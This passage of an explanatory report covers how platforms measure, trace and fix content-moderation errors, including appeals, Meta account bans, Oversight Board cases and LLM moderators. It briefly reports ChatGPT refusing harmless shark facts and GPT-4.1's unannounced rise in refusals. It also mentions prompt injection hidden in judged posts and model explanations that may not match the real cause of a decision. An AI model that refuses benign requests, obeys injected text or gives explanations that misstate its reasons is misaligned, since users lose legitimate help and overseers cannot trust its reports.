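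Teams check all of these signals against a random sample. Every day, experts label a fixed number of removals and a fixed number of posts left up. This costs more than counting removals, but the result doesn't depend on who complains. The table shows how two faults would change the true figures in the running example. The first is a bug that doubles the number of wrongful removals, and the second is a failure to catch 500 extra posts that contain a new slur.

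| | Normal day | Bug | New slur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removals | 9,000 | 9,900 | 9,000 |
| Precision | 90% | 82% | 90% |
| Recall | 81% | 81% | 77% |

The new slur has no effect on removals or precision. If the classifier gives those posts low scores, the score chart will hardly change either. The random sample probably won't reveal the problem quickly, since even 5,000 labels could only narrow the recall estimate to between 72% and 92%. User reports would probably reveal it first.

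### Setting alarm levels

The bug raises total removals by 10%, which may be no more than the usual difference between a Tuesday and a Sunday. The fall in precision is easier to spot. Suppose that experts check 50 removals a day, and that an alarm goes off if ten or more are wrong. Without the bug, they would find about five wrong removals a day, and the alarm would go off by chance about once in 40 days. With the bug, they would find about nine, and the alarm would have a 43% chance of going off on the first day and an 81% chance within three days.

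More daily checks let the team catch a bug sooner. With 200 checks a day and an alarm at 29 mistakes, the team would have a 93% chance of catching the bug on the first day, and false alarms would be about as common as before.

Separate charts for each rule and language help because a bug often affects only one rule or language. If all 900 extra removals came under a rule that normally accounts for 600 a day, that rule's count would jump to 1,500. But if each of 200 charts gave a false alarm once every 40 days, the team would get five a day and soon stop taking them seriously. Setting the alarm at three standard deviations from the usual value, a threshold crossed by chance about 0.3% of the time, would reduce false alarms to about one every two days.

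Comparing each week only with the one before can miss slow drift. If precision falls by 0.3 percentage points a week, no week will look much worse than the last, but after a year precision will be down by about 15 points. A team should therefore compare each week's results with both the previous week's and those from the original approval.

### Who can switch a system off

The costs in the previous section, 4 for a wrongful removal and 1 for a missed violation, can also help the team decide when to stop a system. With those values, automatic removal does more harm than good once precision falls below 80%. The team could investigate when precision drops to, say, 87%, and switch the system off at 80%.

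During the bug, overall precision is 82%, so shutting down the whole system would do slightly more harm than leaving it running. But the affected rule does more harm than good. If 540 of its usual 600 removals are right, it still prevents 540 missed violations, but its 960 wrongful removals now do as much harm as 3,840 missed violations. Staff need to be able to switch off that one rule and send its posts to human reviewers. At 100 posts an hour, reviewing the rule's 1,500 posts would take 15 hours, while reviewing all 9,900 would take 99.

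Somebody on duty must have the authority to switch a rule off at any hour, without first persuading the engineers who built the system or a manager whose targets depend on it. It seems sensible to let one person switch a rule off but require two people to switch it back on, after they have checked a fresh sample.

Companies publish very little about these arrangements. When Meta disclosed the bug that briefly more than doubled its false positives in late 2025, it didn't say which rule was involved, how it noticed the problem, who stopped it or whether it restored what it had removed. If Meta was already wrongly removing about half a million items a day, as Nightingale's totals suggest, the bug added at least another half a million each day it lasted.

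### Why the overturn rate misleads

The overturn rate, the share of appealed decisions that a service reverses, takes little extra work to calculate because people have to decide many of the appeals anyway. It is a poor estimate of the error rate because users choose whether to appeal.

Suppose 20% of the 900 wronged users in the running example appeal, as do 5% of the other 8,100, and reviewers decide every appeal correctly. Then 180 of the 585 appeals succeed, an overturn rate of 31%, although only 10% of removals were wrong. The table shows what happens when one thing changes.

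| | Wrongful removals | Successful appeals | All appeals | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 900 | 180 | 585 | 31% |
| Only 10% of wronged users appeal | 900 | 90 | 495 | 18% |
| Reviewers miss half of the mistakes | 900 | 90 | 585 | 15% |
| A bug doubles wrongful removals | 1,800 | 360 | 765 | 47% |

A company could therefore halve its overturn rate by handling appeals badly. It could also reduce the rate by hiding the appeal form, if that put off people with good cases more than people with bad ones. The general formula is:

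overturn rate = e × a / (e × a + (1 − e) × b)

Here e is the share of removals that were wrong, a is the share of wrong removals that users appeal, and b is the share of correct removals that users appeal. If a and b both halve, the overturn rate stays the same, because only their ratio matters. A team that knew this ratio could calculate e from the overturn rate. But to find the ratio, it would need a random sample of removals, which would give it e directly.

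If reviewers decide appeals correctly, 180 successful appeals mean that at least 180 removals, or 2% of the total, were wrong.

Wronged users may not appeal because they don't know which rule they supposedly broke. Buckley (2025), of the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, quotes a woman who never learned which rule a platform had applied when it removed her video about contraception. She worked out by elimination that the platform had probably treated it as misinformation.

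The same problems affect appeals outside the company. Appeals Centre Europe is an independent body that reviews platforms' decisions for users in the EU, although platforms don't have to follow its rulings. The centre overturned 74% of the decisions it could review between October 2025 and September 2026, up from 59% in its previous report, according to its *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026).

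This doesn't show that platforms got worse. Scams became the largest category of eligible disputes in the last six months of the period, so the mix of cases changed. The centre had also begun letting users give a platform the chance to reverse its decision at first contact, which may have changed which cases reached a reviewer. The two reports also overlap by six months.

Missing evidence is an even bigger problem. MyJoyOnline's *Meta repeatedly snubs EU body over Facebook and Instagram user bans*, a republished BBC report, reports that platforms failed to supply the relevant content in 72% of more than 10,000 cases in the earlier period. The 59% overturn rate applies only to the remaining cases. The rate across all cases could be anywhere from about 17%, if the platforms were right in every case the centre couldn't review, to about 89%, if they were wrong in every one.

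### What appeals are good for

Appeals are much more useful for finding particular mistakes than for measuring how common mistakes are. Suppose a new bug removes 50 harmless posts containing the same place name, and ten of the users appeal successfully. The overall overturn rate rises from 30.8% to 31.9%, which nobody would notice. A random sample of 400 removals would contain about two of these posts. But ten successful appeals involving the same place name on the same day are easy to spot if the team groups appeals by rule, language and wording.

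Patterns in appeals can also suggest where to take a larger sample. Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with 65% of the removals it reviewed under platforms' rules on restricted goods and services (*Transparency Report*, 2026). That is a good reason for a platform to check a few hundred randomly chosen removals under those rules, though 65% isn't the error rate for all of them.

Complaints about moderation can reveal errors that nobody thought to test for. In August 2026, Repro Uncensored's *Coordinated Digital Attacks Target Activists Documenting Albania’s Flamingo Revolution* described dozens of cases of platforms removing posts or restricting or disabling accounts connected to a protest movement. Most appeared to involve coordinated copyright complaints, and some accounts received several notices within minutes. In at least one case, according to the group, the person who filed the complaints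 admitted to being paid $1,800 in cryptocurrency to take down several accounts. The fault lies in how platforms handle copyright complaints, so a better hate speech classifier wouldn't fix it.

Complaints can suggest that a particular group is having trouble with moderation. *Report accuses Meta of systematically suppressing Palestinian content* (Hamit, 2026) describes a study of 3,520 cases submitted to 7amleh, a Palestinian digital rights group, between 2021 and 2025. Where Meta gave a reason, it cited its policy on dangerous organisations and individuals for 57% of the restrictions. In cases involving journalists, the figure was 71%. 7amleh submitted 2,828 appeals for users, and nearly half got no response.

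People came to 7amleh because they thought they had been treated unjustly, so the study can't show how often Meta wrongly restricts Palestinian content or whether it makes this mistake more often than with other content. Meta could find out by sampling removals under that policy and comparing precision across dialects and topics.

### Mistaken account bans

In 2025, more than 500 people told the BBC that Meta had wrongly banned their Facebook or Instagram accounts and that they couldn't appeal or speak to anyone. Some feared the police would get involved, and others worried about their online businesses. Meta repeatedly refused to comment on the problem, but it often lifted bans when the BBC raised individual cases.

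Those reversals suggest that Meta's own appeals process had left some mistaken bans in place. They don't show how common such mistakes were, because the BBC heard only from people who complained, and it may have raised the strongest of their complaints. Users in the EU could also appeal to Appeals Centre Europe, but that rarely helped. Meta supplied the relevant content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 cases about bans, according to MyJoyOnline.

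The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), its first case about a banned account, reports more than 750 eligible public comments, largely from people who didn't understand why Meta had permanently disabled their accounts or thought the reason was wrong. Many said Meta had accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material when they had never posted any. Others had lost their accounts after hackers used them. Some said Meta had rejected their appeals within moments, which made them suspect that no person had reviewed the appeals.

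Meta had promised that people would make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts, but *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the only way to appeal a wrongful ban was often "more AI". Both could be true if software handles the early stages and few appeals reach a person. Meta could clear this up by publishing the share of these appeals that a person decides.

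### Repro Uncensored's counts

Repro Uncensored, the group that documented the Albanian cases, also keeps a wider count of what it calls digital censorship, but reports of its figures differ. Bot Mutiny's *Meta Employees Tell Guardian of AI Moderation Concerns* (2026) repeats the Guardian's report that the group recorded 657 account takedown incidents on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, compared with 210 in all of 2025. Infobae instead describes 657 incidents in 44 countries, of which 514 were on Meta's platforms. The smaller figure for Meta seems more likely, since 657 could easily be the total for all platforms. By either figure, the group recorded more than twice as many incidents on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026 as in all of 2025.

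That doesn't mean wrongful bans more than doubled. Repro Uncensored also helps people recover their accounts, so as more people hear about it, more will report their cases. 7amleh's *Quarterly Report APRIL* (2026), whose own figures fell from 307 in May to 114 in June, similarly warns that a decrease may reflect changes in how users report cases rather than fewer violations of their rights.

The counts also don't establish that each incident was a mistake or that AI caused it. For example, Repro Uncensored tracked takedowns in Brazil around the election, and Meta told the Guardian that it made most of them to comply with court orders or electoral rules. GCN's *Digital rights groups and queer organisations take legal action against Meta* reports that the group is also taking legal action against Meta. This is a reason to want someone else to check its records, though it doesn't make them false.

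Infobae adds that the group has documented a response in only 98 of the 296 cases with a reported appeal, and it isn't known whether a person wrote any of those responses. A team at Meta could look up all 296 cases, which would be far more useful than arguing about the total.

### The Oversight Board's principles on disabled accounts

The Oversight Board published a decision on 4 June 2026 about an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers that had posted two images of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta didn't review either threat promptly. It acted only after she complained to employees she knew, and it didn't identify the threats and disable the account until a second internal review. The board agreed with the ban but criticised the delay, because a user without such connections would have had no recourse.

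It also found gaps in Meta's penalties. Meta doesn't temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its rules. Before a permanent ban, it only stops users from broadcasting live, which many never do. Meta had imposed this restriction on the account ten times. Its published rules were also inconsistent about when users could face a 30-day restriction on posting, with one page giving the threshold as five strikes and another as ten.

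Some press reports describe the board's conclusions as recommendations, but it made no formal ones because the case was a pilot. Instead, it set out principles for Meta and other platforms:

- Platforms should explain which violations lead to an immediate ban, which count as strikes, and how many strikes lead to each penalty.
- Banned users should still be able to see which rule they broke, whether a government requested the action, what part automation played and how to appeal.
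- Users should be able to give written reasons for an appeal. Platforms should not just run the same decision through the same automated process again, and should prioritise human review for borderline cases.
- Platforms should share information about accounts that credibly threaten serious violence.
- Platforms should publish the number of accounts they disable, separating immediate bans from those for repeated violations, with breakdowns by region and language.

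If the system that banned someone also judges their appeal from the same information, it will probably repeat its mistake. The overturn rate will then fall even though just as many people are wrongly banned, which makes it a less reliable measure of the system's errors.

Meta welcomed the decision and said it would provide an update after reviewing the board's proposals, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*. Even if Meta published everything on the board's list, outsiders wouldn't know how many bans were mistakes. To show this, Meta would have to check a random sample of disabled accounts, including those whose owners never appealed, and publish the result.

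## Finding the cause of a failure and fixing it

Meta could estimate how many of its bans were mistakes by reviewing a random sample of disabled accounts, but that wouldn't show why the mistakes happened. A wrongful ban can come from a vague rule, a mislabelled training example or a faulty line of code. Rewriting the rule won't fix the code, so a team has to find the cause before it changes anything.

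### Tracing a mistake to its cause

Suppose an LLM moderator removed a post containing a slur, and the user, who was using the word about herself, won her appeal. Restoring the post is easy, but finding out what went wrong takes longer.

The team starts by collecting similar errors, because a single post has too many features to show which one caused the error. Successful appeals under the same rule are the easiest source, and a search for posts with a similar meaning can find errors that nobody complained about. Majumdar and colleagues took the 1,000 unmoderated Bluesky posts closest in meaning to ones Bluesky had acted on, and judged 34.6% of them to be violations, compared with 2.7% of random posts. They were looking for missed violations, but searching for posts similar to a wrongly removed one should work in much the same way. The team also needs similar posts that the system got right,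 to see how they differ from the errors.

Next, the team reconstructs each decision. It needs the post as it was at the time, the output of every component, the threshold in force, the versions of the model and the policy prompt, and any context the system received. Palla and colleagues propose keeping a "prompt genealogy", a history of every change to a prompt and the reason for it. They admit that documenting every small edit is a lot of extra work, but small edits can change decisions. Software can save each version automatically, as it already does for code, so staff would only have to write down the reasons.

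The team should then rerun the case several times unchanged, because an LLM can give different answers to the same question, before changing one element at a time. If the model labels the post a violation in six of ten unchanged runs, and in two of ten when it is also given the user's bio, the difference could easily be chance. Running all the similar posts with and without the bio gives much stronger evidence of whether the bio matters. After that, the team can try an older model, a paraphrase of the rule or an English translation.

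Here, a cause is something the team could change that would have prevented the mistake without making similar, correct decisions wrong. Deleting the slur from the caption would have saved the post, but doing so for every caption would also save every genuine attack. If adding the bio corrects most of the mistakes and the system still catches the attacks, the cause is missing context. Palla and colleagues note that an error may come from the wording of the policy, the model's interpretation of it, or the combination. Either a clearer rule or a better model might fix the same error, in which case the team can choose the cheaper one.

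Finally, the team estimates how many other mistakes have the same cause. It can use the random sample of 400 removals for this, but not the collection, because it went looking for the cases in the collection. If 13 of the 40 wrongful removals in the sample involve people using slurs about themselves, the cause accounts for about 290 of the 900 wrongful removals, with a range of roughly 140 to 450. For a bug or a faulty database entry, the team may be able to get an exact count from the logs.

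### The signs that different causes leave

Most causes leave a recognisable pattern, and a fairly cheap check can usually confirm it.

| Cause | Typical sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear policy | Experts disagree about the same posts | Have two experts apply the rule separately, then paraphrase it and rerun |
| Wrong labels | The classifier repeats a mistake that reviewers also made | Have experts relabel the most similar training examples |
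| Missing context | Experts make the same mistake when they see only what the system saw | Supply the missing context and rerun |
| Weak language coverage | Errors concentrate in one language or dialect | Rerun a careful translation |
| Bad threshold | Errors cluster just above or below the cut-off | Measure the share of violations at each score |
| Faulty database entry | Near-identical files, all matched to one entry | Delete the entry in a test copy |
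| Software bug | Errors start suddenly, and the action doesn't fit the score | Rerun the cases on the previous version of the software |
| Changed model | Answers on old, unchanged posts shift on one date | Rerun the same posts on the earlier model, if it is still available |
| Deliberate evasion | New spellings, emojis or code words appear after enforcement | Replace the code with plain words and rerun |

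The wording of a rule led to mistaken removals when Facebook began outsourcing nudity moderation to India. Dave Willner, one of Facebook's original moderators and later head of trust and safety at OpenAI, described the episode in a talk that Iyer published in *Transcript* (2024). The rule listed particular things to remove, then told moderators to take down anything else that was sexually explicit. They immediately began removing photos of people kissing and holding hands. They were following the rule as they understood it, so disciplining them would have achieved little while the catch-all instruction remained.

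A model can also learn the wrong lesson from correct labels. Willner recalled that when ChatGPT launched, it refused to give facts about sharks because OpenAI had taught it that violence was bad.

Different causes can produce the same failure. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* describes how a nudity classifier removed an Instagram post about breast cancer symptoms, although the rules allowed such images. The image had "Breast Cancer" written at the top in Portuguese, but the system failed to take the words into account. It may have ignored text in any language, or it may have failed specifically on Portuguese. Rerunning the image with the words in English would have helped to show which.

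After the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023, Meta deliberately lowered the score thresholds at which its classifiers removed content from Israel and Gaza under four policies. According to the board, this led to "drastic removal of non-violating content". A changed model could also cause a sudden rise in errors, but it would give old posts different scores, whereas a threshold change alters only the actions taken on them.

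A team that rents its model from a supplier may get no warning of a change. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, repeatedly asked several models to reproduce the same Wikipedia passages and recorded when they refused. GPT-4.1's refusals of material related to Israel rose substantially in August 2025, without any announcement. The study tested what models will write rather than how they judge users' posts, but a team could detect a similar change in an LLM moderator by running the same old posts through it every day. The reruns wouldn't show whether the supplier had altered the model or a filter around it.

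It can be hard to tell whether a system missed a post because the user evaded detection or because the system lacked context. The board's paper also describes a Polish post that showed a curtain in the colours of the transgender flag, with a phrase about curtains that hang themselves. Meta's systems missed the reference to suicide. The user had admitted to transphobia in their bio, so a system that read the bio might have caught the post without understanding the wordplay.

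### The Colombian police cartoon

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon of the national police crest in which three officers beat a person on the ground. Meta removed it 16 months later. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) traces the removal to one entry in a matching database, which Meta calls a Media Matching Service bank. A reviewer had mistakenly added the cartoon to a bank of material linked to criminal organisations, and software then removed identical images across the platform.

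As a safeguard against this, Meta required two reviewers to agree before an image was added to a bank under that policy. Either both reviewers were wrong or the safeguard failed.

The user appealed, but Meta upheld the removal, this time under its rule on violence and incitement. Meta later accepted that both decisions were wrong. Of the 215 appeals against removals of the cartoon, 210 succeeded. But reversing those removals left the entry in place, so the software could keep removing the cartoon from other people's accounts.

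The fault was unusually easy to diagnose, with identical images, one database entry and a 98% overturn rate. Better detection would not have helped, because Meta's monitoring had already caught the fault and alerted an engineering team around the time of the removal. When the board raised the case a month later, nobody had reviewed or deleted the entry.

Meta counted the removals but barred the board from publishing the total. If one wronged user in five appealed, as in the running example, there were about 1,100 removals, but if one in fifty did, there were nearly 11,000.

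The board recommended that Meta reassess entries with many successful appeals, set a time limit for deleting the bad ones, and publish error rates for its banks under each policy. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, last updated in June 2023, partly accepts the first recommendation. It describes an "appeals circuit breaker" that some teams already used, which suspends an entry after a small number of successful appeals if they make up a reasonable share of the total. With a threshold of five successful appeals and a 50% success rate, it would probably have suspended the cartoon's entry after five or six appeals. Meta also said that it pulled entries with high appeal rates from some established banks within 48 hours. It moves harmless images to "ignore" banks so that the software doesn't remove them again.

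Meta refused to publish the error rates, arguing that figures for individual banks could be misleading because a later step in the process may correct an earlier error. That is a fair point in general, but in this case the later steps corrected 210 removals without fixing what caused them.

### Matching the fix to the cause

Deleting a database entry is about as easy as a fix can be, but some fixes take months or create new errors. In the table below, the time for relabelling comes from Liu and colleagues' account of Meta, and the other times are rough estimates.

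| Fix | Suitable causes | Speed | Main cost | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the policy or prompt | Unclear policy | Hours to edit, days or weeks to test | Experts' time | May change decisions on unrelated posts |
| Move a threshold | Bad threshold | Minutes | Very little | Reduces one kind of error by increasing the other |
| Relabel and retrain | Wrong labels, weak language coverage, evasion | Several months | Expert labelling | The new model makes new mistakes |
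| Delete a database entry | Faulty entry | Minutes | Very little | Real violations that use the same image may get through |
| Add context | Missing context | Weeks or months | Engineering, slower decisions | The system processes more personal data |
| Send cases to people | Cases that software can't judge | The same day, if reviewers are free | Reviewers' time, every day | Delays, and reviewers' own mistakes |
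| Repair the software or restore an old version | Bug, changed model | Minutes to days | Engineering | May undo other improvements |
| Change the product | Errors that keep returning | Months | Engineering | Affects people who broke no rule |

A team often needs both a quick fix and a slower one. For example, it can immediately start sending posts that contain a new code word to reviewers, while experts label enough examples to retrain the classifier.

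After the breast cancer case, Meta improved Instagram's ability to recognise text and other signs that a post was about breast cancer, and sent such posts to human reviewers instead of removing them automatically. According to the Oversight Board, this added 2,500 posts to human review over 30 days in 2023, or about 83 a day, which is a small workload for a service of Instagram's size. The figure doesn't show how many of those posts the reviewers left up, which is what users would care about.

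Changing the product can prevent a mistake before the moderation system has to make a decision. Meta began warning people who were about to post something that likely broke its rules, so that they could edit it first. More than 100 million pieces of content triggered these warnings over 12 weeks in 2023. Some of the warnings probably prevented wrongful removals, but a warning can also help a harasser find wording that the system misses.

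Another change lets users explain themselves when they appeal. In February 2024, Meta received more than seven million appeals against hate speech removals, and eight in ten of those appealing used the new option. A third of these users said they had been joking, and a fifth said they wanted to raise awareness. Anybody can claim to have been joking, so that explanation alone can't justify restoring a post. But the explanations help staff group appeals when they look for a common cause.

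### Does rewriting the prompt work?

The obvious fix for an unclear rule is to rewrite it. In the talk published by Iyer, Willner argued that LLMs had transformed this work. He said writing policy used to be "basically astrology", because policy writers had to guess how moderators would read their words and retraining was too slow to let them test alternatives. An LLM responds to an edited policy at once. He said that when OpenAI first had GPT-4, he and a couple of engineers got its decisions more than 90% consistent with his own within a week or two.

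That is impressively fast, but the figure measures agreement with one person on an unknown mix of posts.

Palla and colleagues tested how much a policy's wording matters. They gave GPT-4o-mini the same policy in several styles and tested it on 2,115 playlist requests that users of a music platform had written and moderators had labelled. The model was most accurate with a version that used headings and bullet points, and least accurate with a wordy one. A concise version and one with altered punctuation led to almost the same overall accuracy, 78.97% and 78.90%, but the model answered some requests differently under each, and accuracy varied by category. A team that looked only at the overall score would have missed these differences.

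Adding facts and examples to the policy improved accuracy on average, so the wordy prompt didn't do worse just because it was longer. The test used an old, small model, and newer ones may be more consistent. When Majumdar and colleagues varied how much policy detail they gave more recent models, 95–96% of decisions stayed the same. Still, if 4% of decisions changed in the running example, that would affect 40,000 posts, more than four times the number removed. Decisions on ordinary posts would probably change less often, because their benchmark deliberately includes many harmful and borderline posts.

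A team can also give the model past decisions as examples instead of detailed rules. In the same study, Gemini 3.5, the best model, did about as well with examples as with rules. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.59 with examples and 0.60 with rules. But using examples made GPT-5.6 cost 32 times as much and slowed the open model Gemma 4 from about 49 posts a minute to 10.

Showing the models the moderated posts most similar to the one under review made them flag far too many posts. One likely reason is that every post then appeared with dozens of similar violations, while the ten harmless examples came from a separate collection of posts by verified organisations. A team that adds violations to a prompt to fix a particular error should probably also add harmless posts that resemble them.

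### Models built to read a policy

An LLM may ignore a rule's details and rely on its own general sense of what is offensive. Chakrabarti and colleagues trained a small model called CoPE to prevent this. They gave it the same posts under contradictory policies, so a post might violate a strict policy but be acceptable under a permissive one. The model could get both answers right only by reading the policy.

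They also developed a way to find unclear wording, which a team could use without training a model. They asked an LLM to reword a policy without changing its meaning, then had an automated system label the same posts under both versions. People reviewed only the posts whose labels differed and used them to revise the policy. They repeated this until the labels from the two versions agreed with an F1 score above 0.9. The method finds rules whose effect depends on phrasing, but it misses cases where the system makes the same mistake under both versions.

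CoPE scored 91% (F1) on hate speech, compared with 87% for GPT-4o, and the two tied at 84% on a dataset from outside the project. CoPE scored only 73% on harassment, but GPT-4o did far worse, with a recall of 17%. GPT-4o is now old, and most of the tests used the team's own data. Willner and Chakrabarti also work for Zentropi, which released CoPE. CoPE outputs only 0 or 1, so it gives staff no explanation to help them diagnose an error.

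OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard explains its answers. In the *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, the larger version scored 82.9% (F1) on the company's public moderation test, against 79.8% for GPT-5, but was slightly behind GPT-5 on a test of toxic chat. On an internal test involving several policies, it was 46.3% accurate and GPT-5 was 43.2% accurate, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. A team fixing a policy needs to know whether a model changes its answers correctly when someone edits the rule, and the public tests can't show this because their labels are fixed.

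Some safety models barely respond to a new policy. Majumdar and colleagues tested Llama Guard, which Meta trained on a fixed list of harms. Giving it Bluesky's rules raised its F1 score on random posts from 0.14 to 0.24, while the general-purpose model it was based on scored 0.44. Rewriting the prompt again would probably do little to improve a model like this.

### When the explanation isn't the cause

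Willner debugs by asking the model why it made a decision, then changing the policy in response. He called the replies "reason-shaped answers" and argued that it doesn't matter whether they reflect real reasoning, as long as the edits work. Developers now build models to explain their decisions. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a small model that can write out its reasoning and cite the categories a post violated, so that staff can audit the decision. OpenAI trained the internal predecessor of gpt-oss-safeguard to make consistent judgements and explain them, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*.

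A model's explanation of its decision can be sensible and still be wrong about the cause. If a change in punctuation flips a decision, the model is unlikely to mention the punctuation and will probably cite a rule that supports whichever answer it gave. People do this too. When Meta rejected the appeal over the Colombian cartoon, it kept its wrong decision and justified it with a different rule.

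Majumdar and colleagues asked two models to quote the parts of Bluesky's policy that supported their decisions. When the models disagreed about whether a post was rude or acceptable, one more often quoted the definition of rudeness and the other the exceptions. Those passages are a good place for a policy writer to look for the cause. About 40% of the 177 rules never appeared in either model's explanations, but it would be rash to delete them on that evidence, because they may still affect decisions. A team can test this by removing the rules and rerunning the posts.

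An explanation is therefore best treated as a guess that the team can test. If the model's explanation for removing the post is that nothing indicated the user belonged to the group, staff can add that information and see whether the decision changes. Willner's method works in practice because it includes such a test, in which he changes the policy and looks at the new decisions. Without a rerun, the explanation would be weak evidence of what went wrong.

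Neumann and colleagues doubt that prompts can reliably govern a model. They point to the developer's own instructions and to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the model in the material it is judging. They call for sensitivity analyses, which measure how much decisions change with the prompt's wording, and conclude that LLMs should only assist human decisions. They base their argument on earlier research, and their short paper contains no experiments.

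Palla and colleagues' results strongly support sensitivity analysis. The broader conclusion is harder to accept on reliability grounds, because people aren't guaranteed to be reliable either. Willner recalled asking 12 experienced Facebook employees to decide separately which images to report as child abuse material. They agreed only about 40% of the time. Neumann and colleagues also argue that a model can't take responsibility for a decision, and better accuracy wouldn't answer that objection.

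### Testing a fix before release

Suppose the team concludes that its policy prompt doesn't explain reclaimed slurs clearly enough, and adds an exception for them. It tests the new prompt on the million posts in the running example. The new prompt leaves up 550 posts that the old one removed, of which 300 are harmless and 250 are violations.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Removals | 9,000 | 8,450 |
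| Wrongful removals | 900 | 600 |
| Missed violations | 1,900 | 2,150 |
| Precision | 90% | 92.9% |
| Recall | 81% | 78.5% |

Whether this change is an improvement depends on how bad each kind of error is. If a wrongful removal has a weight of 4 and a missed violation a weight of 1, the change subtracts 1,200 from the total error score and adds 250. With the weights Yadav mainly used, 1 for a wrongful removal and 5 for a missed violation, it subtracts 300 and adds 1,250. The two prompts score equally when a missed violation is 1.2 times as bad as a wrongful removal. A team should also read the 250 additional missed violations before deciding, because missing 250 crude insults is less serious than missing 250 threats.

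A third option is to send the 550 posts to human reviewers, which would take five and a half hours a day at 100 posts an hour. With the first set of costs and 0.3 per review, these posts would cost 165 if the reviewers made no mistakes, compared with 250 for leaving them all up. But if the reviewers got 10% of the posts wrong, the cost would rise to 310, and using the new prompt without human review would be better.

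The change might also have caused errors unrelated to slurs. To check, the team runs a regression test, which means rerunning earlier cases. The test set should include mistakes the team has already fixed, along with cases from other rules and languages. The team should look at which decisions changed, because the overall score will be identical if the new prompt fixes 20 cases and breaks 20 others. Running the old prompt twice shows how many decisions change by chance.

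A small test set can miss errors that a change introduces. If a change breaks 1% of the decisions on satire, a set with 100 satirical posts has a 37% chance of containing none of the affected posts. With 300 posts, the chance falls to 5%. The team should also add each mistake it finds to the set, so that a later edit can't bring it back unnoticed.

After the test, the team can release the new prompt to 10% of posts while the old one runs on the same posts without acting on them. The two would disagree on about 55 posts a day, and experts could label all of them in an hour or two. If the team instead compared that 10% with another 10% still under the old prompt, the experts would have to label about 1,700 removals, and the improvement in precision would barely stand out from chance.

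A team can diagnose and reverse a failure more easily if it releases one change at a time and keeps the old prompt ready to restore. If it changes the prompt and the threshold on the same day and complaints rise, it will have to start the diagnosis again to find out which change was responsible.

### Restoring posts and removing penalties

Fixing the system does not help people whose posts it has already removed. The Oversight Board reported that after it took up the Colombian case, Meta restored the remaining copies of the cartoon and reversed the strikes and account restrictions that came with the removals. This was fairly simple because the images were identical, so one decision covered them all.

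Restoring posts after a change to a prompt is harder. If the old prompt had been in use for 30 days, it would have removed 16,500 posts that the new one would leave up. About 9,000 of them would be harmless and the other 7,500 would be violations. Restoring them all would put the violations back online, but restoring none would be unfair to the users whose posts were harmless. Reviewing all 16,500 would take 165 hours. The team could start with posts by users who lost their accounts, then review posts that are still topical, since restoring a post about a protest is much less useful after the protest is over.

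Penalties need separate attention because they build up. If a user lost the right to post after a fifth strike, and the second strike was a mistake, the team has to delete that strike, recalculate the later penalties, and lift any that the user would not have received without it. The Oversight Board warns that automation can add violations so quickly that it disables an account before people have much chance to intervene.

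The team also has to correct its own records, including any training data that still labels the wrongly removed posts as violations.

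## Why human checks on machine decisions fail, and how to test them

A team that asks people to review 16,500 removals before restoring any of them relies on the reviewers to notice which ones were wrong. So does a company that sends borderline posts or appeals to a person. Reviewers often miss the machine's mistakes, particularly when the screen already shows its decision.

### How review becomes a rubber stamp

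Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. A moderator may approve a wrongful removal because the software recommended it, or miss a threat because the software didn't flag it. *Power Echoes* (2026), a paper on bias in moderation, cites earlier research in which moderators relied too heavily on algorithmic suggestions and made much the same decisions as the software.

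Anchoring affects even people who do check. Their judgement shifts towards the first answer they see, so a reviewer who would otherwise have taken a post as a joke may look for signs of harassment, and believe they have found them, after seeing "harassment, 94%" at the top of the screen.

Reviewers find it harder to stay alert when errors are rare. If a system is wrong in one case out of 50, a reviewer can approve dozens of its decisions in a row and be right every time, which makes it hard to keep checking each one carefully. Quotas make this worse. At 100 posts an hour, a reviewer has 36 seconds for each. Agreeing may take one click, while disagreeing may mean choosing another rule and writing a reason, so a reviewer who has fallen behind has a strong incentive to agree.

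In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents and concluded that they require oversight that most people can't provide. In the research he reviews, people follow bad algorithmic advice and override good advice. Police in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct about three times as often as they were. When American judges overruled risk scores, they frequently did so to detain people the algorithm had recommended for release. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

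Green also argues that human oversight makes flawed systems seem safe and shifts the blame when they fail. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a faulty facial recognition match, the police chief and the technology companies blamed the investigators. Green holds the people who chose the system more responsible. A platform could similarly blame a contractor who had 36 seconds to review a post.

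Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, which nobody can check when they are made. Moderators usually have the post in front of them, which should make mistakes easier to spot, but more recent experiments suggest that spotting them is still difficult.

### Experiments with wrong suggestions

In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) asked 450 people in Germany, who were ordinary users rather than moderators, to report illegal posts in a simulated feed and choose the law that each post broke. A third had no AI help, a third saw one suggested law with a short reason, and a third saw arguments for and against several laws. Everyone with AI help got good advice on one illegal post and bad advice on another.

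| | One suggested answer | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

The arguments helped most when the AI's answer was nearly right, which was also when a single suggestion misled people most.

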